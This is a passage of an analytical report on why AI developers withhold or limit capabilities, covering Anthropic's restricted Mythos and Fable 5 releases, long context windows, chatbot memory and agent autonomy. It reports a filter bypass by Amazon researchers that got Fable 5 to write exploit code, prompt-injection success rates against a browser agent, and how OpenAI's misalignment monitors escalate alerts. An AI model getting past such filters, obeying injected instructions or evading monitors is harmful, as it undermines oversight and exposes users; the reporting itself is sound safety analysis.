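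These examples are fairly solid evidence because the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws by the time Anthropic described them. The Next Web reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

A delay of a few months can help even if other companies soon catch up, because finding a flaw now takes much less time than fixing it. Someone has to confirm the flaw is real, tell the maintainers, write a patch and get people to install it. Anthropic said in June that this work had become the bottleneck. It expected many other developers to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, so defenders had limited time to get ahead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*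 mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that had already been disclosed. An attacker with such a model could exploit a newly announced flaw long before most people had installed the fix.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that a lack of resources was the reason for the limited release. Lee reports that the company said it was motivated purely by safety. That claim is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft, in which Anthropic had made efficiency a condition of general release.

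Anthropic's work on safeguards is more persuasive than its denials. In the month before it released a public version, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which it acknowledged hurt it with customers. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if it were only waiting for chips. But these efforts don't rule out a chip shortage, since a company with both problems would also have needed the safeguards.

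Sceptics could also point to a footnote in the system card, in which Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The footnote is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself and the automation of research, but not hacking by customers. It does show that the decision was discretionary, so Anthropic was free to consider its computing costs too.

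### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the limited launch, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model and price but no cybersecurity filters.

Fable 5 uses smaller AI systems called *classifiers* to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also caught harmless requests. A test of Fable 5 therefore measures the classifiers as well as the model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking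 for a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress.

Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said in an interview that the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that it knew of no other developer that had. The final tests may have finished that week, or Anthropic may not have wanted to announce its plans early. The company may also have relaxed its standard, but outsiders have no way to check.

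The price had meanwhile fallen by 60%, but this doesn't show that the running cost had fallen as much. At the usual industry rate of decline, fivefold to tenfold a year, the cost would have fallen by only a quarter to a third in nine weeks. Even at the faster rate, a 60% fall would take about five months. The new model may have been unusually efficient, or Anthropic may have accepted a thinner margin. The April price may also have been well above cost, since the company had little reason to encourage heavy use.

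Some shortage of capacity clearly remained in June. Customers who paid by the token had full access to Fable 5 from the first day, but subscribers, who pay a flat fee, would get it for only two weeks unless they paid extra. Anthropic promised to extend that period "[i]f capacity allows" and to make the model a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity.

At Fable 5's retail price, $100 buys two million output tokens, excluding the charge for input. At Mythos Preview's price, it would have bought only 800,000. Penn recommended Fable 5 for long projects that could run overnight, so a keen subscriber could use far more computing than the monthly fee would cover.

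### Suspension and return

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. PBS reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to White House officials.

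Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. The company later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the technique hadn't unlocked the abilities that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

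The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

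For those nearly three weeks, the models don't count as withheld in this report's sense, because Anthropic wanted to sell them and the government stopped it. Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could have disrupted Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Even a company that didn't care about harm to outsiders would now have a strong business reason to build good filters.

Subscribers came back to new limits, under which they could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. Hours before the offer was due to end, and after users complained, Anthropic extended it to 12 July (Sharma, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*). It then extended the offer again, to 19 July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash*.

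On 20 July Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for what they used. Pro subscribers still pay by use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

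The shortage hadn't ended. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was still investing in capacity and that ordinary usage limits fell by a third on the same day. Since subscribers could use only half of the reduced allowance on Fable 5, they got about a third of the old limit. Anthropic had freed capacity for the model partly by restricting other use. How much capacity a new model needs therefore depends on how tightly the company is willing to limit its use, and a strong competitor can change that decision even if the company adds no chips.

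### How to identify the binding constraint

The public got the lower price and the new filters on the same day, so outsiders can't tell from the timing whether cost or danger had delayed the release. Cost would be the likely explanation if Anthropic had finished its filters in April but waited for a lower price, and danger would be more likely if the price had fallen in April but the release had waited for filters.

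The statement of 2 June suggests that the filters were the last thing to be ready. The chip shortage continued after the release, so it evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from selling the model by the token. It might still have prevented sales in April, when the version Anthropic had was probably more expensive to run and the company had less computing power.

Comparing who could get each version, and at what price, is more informative. The table includes a later model, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

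| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input / output | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | $25 / $125 | Selected partners, for cybersecurity |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | $10 / $50 | The public, with filters |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Selected partners, without cybersecurity filters |
| Mythos 5.2 | Late 2026 | $8 / $40 | Vetted security and life-science users |

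Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so running costs can't explain why anyone could buy Fable 5 while only selected partners got Mythos 5. Because the important difference is the filters, danger is almost certainly why Mythos 5 didn't get a general release.

The same method gives a different answer for Fable 5 subscriptions. Subscribers faced losing access after two weeks, while customers who paid by the token did not. Both groups used the same model with the same filters, so danger can't explain the difference, but limited capacity and flat fees can.

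Both comparisons begin in June, but the dispute is about the original decision in April. No filtered version of Mythos Preview was on sale then, so nobody can make the same comparison for that decision.

The choice of partners in April is harder to interpret. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many other people depend on, and gave them free usage rather than selling access to the highest bidder. It also limited them to cybersecurity, although other tasks, such as drafting contracts, occupy chips in the same way. These choices fit a concern about hackers, but a company short of chips might also have started with about fifty organisations and one permitted use to keep demand down.

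A company that lacks only chips can raise its price until demand matches supply, but ordinary customers could not buy access to Project Glasswing at any price. Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much as Mythos Preview did, and Anthropic still sells it only to vetted users. This is good evidence that price alone has never rationed the unfiltered models. It is weaker evidence against a shortage in April, because a company may prefer to limit access to a few partners, even if it was short of chips, rather than attract bad publicity with a very high price. In July, subscribers complained loudly about having to pay extra for a much cheaper model.

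Anthropic would probably have withheld the unfiltered Mythos Preview as too dangerous even if it had had unlimited chips. It's much less clear what it would have done if good filters had existed in April. It might have sold a filtered version at $125 per million output tokens, in which case the lack of filters was what prevented a release. Or it might have kept to its draft and waited until the model was more efficient, in which case removing either obstacle alone would probably not have led to a release.

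The pay-by-use launch in June suggests that Anthropic might have been able to sell the model earlier at a high price, while the leaked draft suggests that it hadn't intended to. To choose between these two readings, an outsider would need to know what the model cost to run in April, how many chips Anthropic could have spared and when the filters first passed Anthropic's tests. Anthropic hasn't published any of this information.

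## Persistent memory

A language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training, don't change during a conversation, so a developer that wants a chatbot to remember its users has to add memory. It can include everything the user has said in each prompt, have software keep short notes and show the model the relevant ones, or continue training the model so that each user ends up with slightly different weights. By late 2026, customers could buy long prompts and stored notes, within limits, but nobody had convincingly shown that retraining a model for each user works well enough to sell.

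### Google's 10-million-token test

A model's *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can process at once. The window must hold the question, any documents, the earlier conversation and the answer. According to AI Toolbox, when a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest tokens drop out and the model effectively forgets them.

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard context window of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 for earlier Gemini models. A limited group of developers and business customers could try a window of 1 million. Gartenberg (2024) adds in *What is a long context window?*, a post on Google's blog, that the company had successfully tested 10 million tokens in research. The team had originally aimed for 128,000, until Nikolay Savinov, one of its leaders, suggested a million.

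A long enough context window can substitute for some training. On its own, Gemini couldn't translate English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. When researchers put the language's only grammar manual in the prompt, the model translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same book.

Even the million-token window needed a lot of computation, and Google was still working to reduce the delay before an answer. Savinov told Gartenberg that 10 million tokens was "already close to the thermal limit" of Google's chips. Epoch AI later wrote that Google chose not to release the 10-million-token version because of its high cost. This is one of the clearer cases of a company withholding a capability over cost, although Gartenberg's post gives no scores for the longest prompts. Finding a fact in 10 million tokens is also much easier than reasoning about all of them.

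### How much hardware a long prompt needs

Each time a model generates a token, it determines how relevant each earlier token is, a process called *attention*. Every layer of the model turns each token into a *key*, which the model uses to calculate the token's relevance, and a *value*, the information the token contributes if it is relevant. Recalculating every key and value for each new token would be very slow, so the software stores them in a part of the chips' memory called the *key-value cache*.

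Take a model with 80 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are sets of keys and values that the model computes in parallel. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes. The storage for one token is

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 328 kilobytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens need about 328 gigabytes. That is more than four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, for one user, before leaving any room for the model itself.

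| Window (tokens) | Cache in the example model | 80-gigabyte chips filled | A product or test with this window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10 GB | 0.1 | Gemini app, free |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 0.5 | Gemini app, Plus plan |
| 1 million | 328 GB | 4.1 | Gemini app, Pro and Ultra plans |
| 10 million | 3.3 TB | 41 | Google's 2024 research test |

The context window sizes for each plan come from Google, whose models may be designed quite differently from the example. The large differences between plans still make sense if long prompts are expensive. A free user may have the same model as a subscriber but a window about one-thirtieth as long, so neither danger nor missing technology can explain the limit.

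Newer designs shrink the cache. In *sliding-window attention*, a layer uses only a fixed number of the most recent tokens, so it can discard the keys and values of older ones. *Primers • Gemma 4* describes how Google's downloadable Gemma 4 model alternates these layers with ones that use the whole prompt. The model also reuses some keys and values across layers. *Linear attention* replaces the growing list of keys and values with a running summary of fixed size. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three linear layers for every full-attention layer. The same ratio in the example model would reduce its million-token cache from 328 gigabytes to about 82, plus a small fixed amount. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve that, to about half of one chip's memory.

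*Sparse attention*, in which a layer uses only selected earlier tokens, mainly saves computation. It may save little storage, because the model could still need any earlier token later.

Calculation matters because, with full attention, doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Epoch AI measured how long several models took to start answering prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the delay rose more and more steeply as the prompt grew. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 took about the same extra time for each additional token, which suggests that it relies much less on full attention.

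At a million tokens, the wait before a model starts answering hardly matters. Epoch AI's fitted curves put it at about 14 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 13 for Sonnet 5. If the curves held up to 10 million tokens, the wait would be about 14 minutes for Terra and a little over two minutes for Sonnet 5. Epoch AI treats such figures as a stress test because they extrapolate far beyond anything it measured.

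### Windows in late 2026

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing thirtyfold a year. The largest developers' windows have barely grown since. AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 tokens for the Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for all its latest models, including Haiku 5.5, the successor to the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models* lists a larger window, 2 million tokens, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

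*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a million-token context window on GPT-4.1, but only through its API, then sold GPT-5.2 with 256,000 tokens and restored the larger window with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A developer can therefore sell a capability, leave it out of a newer model and bring it back within about a year.

OpenAI still discourages very long prompts. Codex, its coding tool, normally replaces older material with a summary before the conversation reaches 272,000 tokens, and Epoch AI notes that senior employees have advised against raising this limit. Prices rise at the same length. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a price list from Amazon's cloud business, lists input at $10 per million tokens in the shorter tier and $20 in the longer one. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts on 13 March 2026, as Willison recorded at the time.

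Long histories are expensive even at a flat price per token, because the model has to take in the whole history again with each message. Developers discount text they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, against $8 for new input. Continuing a conversation of 900,000 tokens would then cost 18 cents a message before any new text, or $1.80 on Astra at Amazon's price. The discount ends when the cache expires, which is after 30 minutes in Amazon's price list, so someone who comes back the next day would have to pay for the whole history again, at $7.20 on Fable 5.2 or $18 on Astra.

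Nearly three years after Google's test, the leading companies still don't sell a 10-million-token context window, and cost may no longer be the main reason. If the price of using a model falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a window that costs ten times as much to serve should become affordable in 12 to 17 months. One that costs a hundred times as much, as full attention over a prompt ten times longer would, should take two to three years. Those rates come from tests of ordinary questions, so they are a rough guide, but they suggest that at least an expensive version should have been possible by now.

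A more likely obstacle is that models use very long prompts badly. Meta advertised a context window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, a model anyone can download, but AI Central's *The million token models* reports that in independent tests its recall worsened past about one million. Some models fail much earlier. Epoch AI points to Vending Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes start behaving erratically and lose large sums long before their context windows are full.

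Customers may not get the whole advertised context window either. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* describes complaints from people whose plans were advertised as offering up to a million tokens. These complaints can't establish how much text the app keeps, but an app can save money on every message by sending the model less text than it can process.

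### Notes about the user

Written notes take up far less room. A million tokens of English is about 4 megabytes of plain text, roughly 1/80,000 the size of the example model's cache for the same words, and a memory feature usually keeps only a small selection. Software determines what to write down, when to revise it and which notes to add to the prompt when the user starts a new chat. The model reads them like any other text, so its weights don't have to change.

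OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates ChatGPT's first memory feature to April 2024. The feature mostly saved things that users asked it to remember, such as an upcoming trip to Singapore. McKay's *ChatGPT's Memory Feature Rolls Out to Most Users* reports that it went first to paying subscribers outside Europe and Korea. Subscribers in those two places waited about five months, until September, when TestingCatalog, a site that follows new features in AI apps, reported that memory had reached them.

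In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that picks out useful details from past conversations without being asked. Subscribers in the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland again had to wait. Maginative's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember Your Past Conversations* attributes the delay to additional regulatory review. LatestLY reports that OpenAI has since completed the rollout there. According to The Decoder (2025), people in these countries saw a prompt before the feature started. Elsewhere it turned on automatically for anyone who already used memory.

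Europeans were waiting for the same software on the same paid plans, so neither computing cost nor a general shortage of chips explains the delay. In the release rule, legal review and a separate consent screen are part of $S$, the cost of operating and supporting a feature. They can delay a release by months even when the engineering is finished.

Free users had to wait mostly because of cost. In 2025 they got a lighter version that recalled only recent chats. In 2026 OpenAI announced a new version of dreaming, first for American subscribers, and said it would reach free users over the following weeks. The company had cut the computation needed to serve free users about fivefold, and said this was the first version for them that met its quality standard and was practical to run at that scale.

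The scale matters because dreaming uses computation even for people who may never notice it. As an invented example, suppose the process reads 20,000 tokens of old conversation per user each day, at $1 per million tokens. That costs 2 cents a person, or $10 million a day for 500 million users. A fivefold saving would cut the total to $2 million a day. With costs on this scale, a company might give the feature to people paying $20 a month and withhold it from everyone else.

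OpenAI had also been working to keep ChatGPT's notes up to date. With an outdated note, ChatGPT might recommend takeaway restaurants in Singapore to someone who flew home weeks ago. The new system is supposed to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as a past event once the trip is over. Free users got memory that was both cheaper to run and better, so cost alone can't explain the delay.

Anthropic released memory for Claude later than OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and started with customers who paid more. In August 2025, Claude could search old chats when a user asked it to. Business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans got automatic memory in September, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Max subscribers got it on 23 October, and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got it over the following days. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory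 features* (2025) noted that even free ChatGPT users already had some long-term memory.

In September 2025, VentureBeat described Claude's memory as opt-in, unlike ChatGPT's and Gemini's. Anthropic later turned memory on by default for individual users on the Free, Pro and Max plans, though people on business plans still have to turn it on, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. In July 2026, the company replaced a daily summary of each user's chats with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations, according to its release notes. Users can read, correct or delete the entries.

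Google launched a similar feature for Gemini, called Saved Info, but had withdrawn it by early September 2024, as ChatGPT's version was reaching Europe. TestingCatalog called it a failed attempt. When Anthropic launched memory for businesses a year later, VentureBeat described Gemini as storing and using past conversations without being asked.

All three companies therefore offer memory in the form of stored notes, and the main remaining limits are on what the notes may contain. Claude doesn't save information about health, race, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. Even then, it won't save criminal history, immigration status or government identity numbers. Remembering a conviction is no harder than remembering that someone has a dog, so Anthropic could release this capability but chooses not to. Anthropic says the limits protect users' safety and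 privacy. They also protect the company from the bad press it would get if Claude brought up an old conviction while helping with a job application.

Less serious mix-ups can also annoy users, such as when a detail from a private conversation turns up in work for a client. In August 2025 OpenAI let users confine memory to a single project, a control that Willison had asked for three months earlier in *ChatGPT release notes*. Each such control makes memory more expensive to support, because the company has to explain it, test it and deal with complaints when it doesn't work as people expect.

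### A better model gets more from its notes

The same memory feature can become more useful when the developer pairs it with a stronger model. Anthropic tested this with *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players build a deck as they fight through several acts. Players who lose must start over, so notes about which cards and tactics worked can help on the next attempt.

Anthropic let two models write to files and read them later. The files improved Fable 5's gameplay three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

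Anthropic gave these results as ratios, without the underlying scores, so a threefold difference could mean a gain of 30 points against 10, or of 3 against 1. The results also come from a single card game, which may suit learning from notes unusually well. The result is still plausible, because a model has to notice what is worth recording, write it clearly and recognise later when it applies, and a stronger model could be better at all of this.

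Notes also make up for some of the context that customers lose because they can't buy the 10-million-token model. Anthropic said that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks, although its context window holds only one million. For many customers, that may be nearly as good as having the larger window.

### Changing the weights for each user

Some knowledge is hard to write down. An experienced accountant may see that a set of figures looks wrong before being able to explain why, and a page of notes won't teach a newcomer to do the same. Further training might give a model this kind of skill, because it changes how the model processes everything it reads. A developer could keep a separate version of the model for each user, trained on that user's conversations and corrections.

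Keeping a separately trained version of a model for each user would be awkward to run. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so full copies for a million users would need 140 petabytes of storage. Developers can instead save a small set of changes for each user, called an *adapter*, and apply it to a shared model. Adapters 1% of the model's size would reduce the total to a manageable 1.4 petabytes. But chips are cheapest to run when they process many users' requests at once with the same weights. With personal versions, the system has to fetch each user's adapter, do some separate calculation for it, and repeat the training whenever there is something new to learn.

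Deleting information becomes harder too. European privacy law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. A company can delete a note from a file, but in a trained model the same fact may have slightly altered millions of weights, with no single place to remove it from. If a user closes an account, the company can delete the whole adapter. Removing one conversation while keeping the rest is much harder, and the surest method is to retrain the adapter without it. An erasure request might also come from someone the user discussed, such as a colleague.

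Safety testing relies on customers getting the model that the developer tested. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals or change its behaviour in other ways, and a developer can't run a full set of tests on millions of versions that change every night. Testing a sample would catch common problems but miss rare ones. If training went badly wrong for one user in 100,000, a service with 100 million users would have 1,000 faulty versions. A test of 1,000 versions chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

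Support staff would have trouble diagnosing the same rare faults. When a customer reports a strange answer, staff can normally try the question on the standard model or look at the customer's saved notes. If the customer's model had personal weights, the standard model might not reproduce the fault. Staff would need the customer's version from the time of the fault, so the developer would have to keep old versions, and staff would need permission to use a model trained on private conversations. Even if they reproduced the answer, they might not find out which conversation had caused it.

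These problems are serious but solvable. Developers have for years let business customers pay for extra training on their own examples, so separate versions of a model can work on a small scale. These customers normally choose the examples, train once and test the result before using it. A personal assistant that learned from ordinary conversation would lack most of those checks.

### Continual learning is still unproven

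*Continual learning is* a model's ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill after release. Some researchers use the term only when the model's weights change. Epoch AI uses it more broadly, for any method that lets a model keep acting on what it has learned. By this definition, a chatbot with good notes already does a little continual learning. Epoch AI calls the lack of continual learning one of the biggest bottlenecks to the usefulness of current AI.

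Epoch AI argues that very long context windows could extend a model's memory much further. It estimates that a person who reads and thinks in words all day gets through about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 35 million a year, so a window of 40 million tokens might hold many months of work experience. Screen recordings would need far more room. At two images a second and 250 tokens an image, a million tokens last about half an hour and 10 million less than six hours.

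In the example model, 40 million tokens would need a cache of 13 terabytes, enough to fill 164 chips. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to condense its experience and connect new information with old. OpenAI's dreaming already does something similar on a small scale, but it produces short written memories. A model might instead learn a compressed key-value cache, which could hold knowledge that is hard to put into words. It is unclear how well either approach would work over months of real use.

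There is even less evidence for continual updates to a model's weights. New training can damage what a model already knows (*catastrophic forgetting*), and a model that learns from its own conversations may also learn its own mistakes. No leading developer appears to have publicly shown a general assistant that trains on one person's work for months, becomes more reliable and keeps its other abilities. Until one does, this is unfinished research and doesn't belong in the overhang, even if companies would have operational reasons to withhold it.

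A convincing demonstration would also have to show that changing a model's weights works better than the cheaper alternative of keeping notes. The obvious experiment is to give two copies of a model the same months of work, let one change its weights and the other keep good notes, and then compare them on new and old tasks. If the copy with notes did as well, a developer would have little reason to maintain personal weights.

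## Autonomous action and the burden of running it

An agent can already do many jobs that its developer won't let it do unsupervised. Someone who asks one to buy a train ticket may have to stay at the screen, type in the card details and approve the purchase. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's independence separately from its ability. It describes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches. A developer can therefore sell a very capable model but allow it little independence.

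### How products limit autonomy

The most common control is to require the user's approval. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands. It must wait for permission before doing anything outside the sandbox, even fetching something from the internet.

These interruptions can take up hours of a person's time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would each have needed a person's approval. At 15 seconds each, that would have taken three hours. OpenAI instead had a second agent review them, which approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the rejected cases, so a person had to step in only three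 times.

Developers also cap how long or how often customers can use an agent, restrict the tools and websites it can reach, and start with a small group of users. OpenAI used most of these controls in January 2025 when it released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. At first, only US subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it. Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, had the user enter passwords and card numbers, and refused banking transactions.

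OpenAI's safety report on Operator helps explain the caution. An early version, which OpenAI had not yet trained to ask for confirmation, made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were more serious, including emails to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards cut the risk by about 90%. Operator also often failed without doing any harm. It completed 38% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, compared with about 72% for people.

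In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, which it limited to 40 requests a month on the $20 plan and 400 on the $200 plan. The limit rose in proportion to the price, so computing cost was probably a reason for it.

Anthropic was more worried about attacks when it launched a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. A web page or email can contain hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's, a trick called *prompt injection*. In Anthropic's tests, these attacks worked 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The company started with 1,000 subscribers and blocked the agent from financial websites. By November, using a newer model and better defences, it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded. It opened the product to everyone on its Max plans that month and to other paying customers in December.

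The two Anthropic tests weren't identical, so the improvement from 11% to 1% is only approximate. Still, access widened as the failure rate fell, which suggests the failures were the main obstacle. In August the browser agent followed instructions from about one hostile page in nine, so it was unfinished rather than withheld.

### How much autonomy people actually use

The evidence about what happens after release is much better for coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow in full. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

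A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. This increase didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which Anthropic took as a sign that it came partly from people learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

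Claude Code normally asks before each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many experienced users had apparently stopped checking every step and watched for trouble instead.

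Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex work it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower than 73%. It could also be higher, because customers may check an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

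Rare irreversible actions become more likely as a run gets longer. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a run of $n$ actions would be

$$1 - 0.992^n.$$

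That comes to about 8% for ten actions and 55% for a hundred. Real agents differ, since one that only edits code may never send an email. Most irreversible actions also do no harm, but a user who checks only the finished work will sometimes find a mistake too late to undo it.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it reported that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

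METR's figure measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs, so it doesn't show a gap. If Claude did five hours of human work in 40 minutes, METR's estimate and Anthropic's figure for the longest turns could both be accurate without anyone holding the model back. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. And at a 50% success rate, a user has good reason not to leave the agent alone for long.

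The smooth rise in the longest turns is better evidence. If people could get longer runs from the same models just by trusting them more, the models must have had some unused ability in October, though this doesn't show how much was left by January. Long turns also aren't always useful. In 17% of interruptions, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The longest turns got shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI, reports that the turns lengthened again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Better models may therefore matter more than they seemed to in the autumn figures.

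Better models could explain the staff figures too, since Anthropic released several between August and December. Staff may have interrupted Claude less because it needed less help. Anthropic's figures for turn lengths and automatic approval cover only interactive sessions of Claude Code. They leave out automated runs, which are the most independent uses and which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

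Even if there is a large gap, the developer isn't responsible for most of it. Anthropic already sells automatic approval, and users who leave it off are being careful with their own files. The developer chooses the default setting, and defaults can matter a lot, as they did for ChatGPT's reasoning models, but this one holds back very little because any customer can change it.

### What supervision costs

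Developers themselves have more reason to withhold autonomy when supervision is expensive. In the release rule, supervision is mostly an operating cost, $S$, though the computation needed for monitoring could equally go in $C$.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so an agent that costs $50 to run would need another $10 of monitoring. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers before a person got involved.

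A spokesperson said that the 20% compute cost of OpenAI's new safety monitoring reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so the total cost isn't public.

The monitors also need people to respond to their alerts. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

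Reviewing alerts probably isn't the main expense of monitoring coding agents. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* describes an earlier version of OpenAI's system, which produced about 1,000 moderate alerts for people to review. Many came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. If each alert took an hour to review, one person would have needed about six months to review them all.

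Overnight staffing costs more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes just over four people working 40 hours each, and three teams would need about 13 in total. People on call can sleep between alerts, which may reduce the number needed. OpenAI's account of the system includes no staffing figures.

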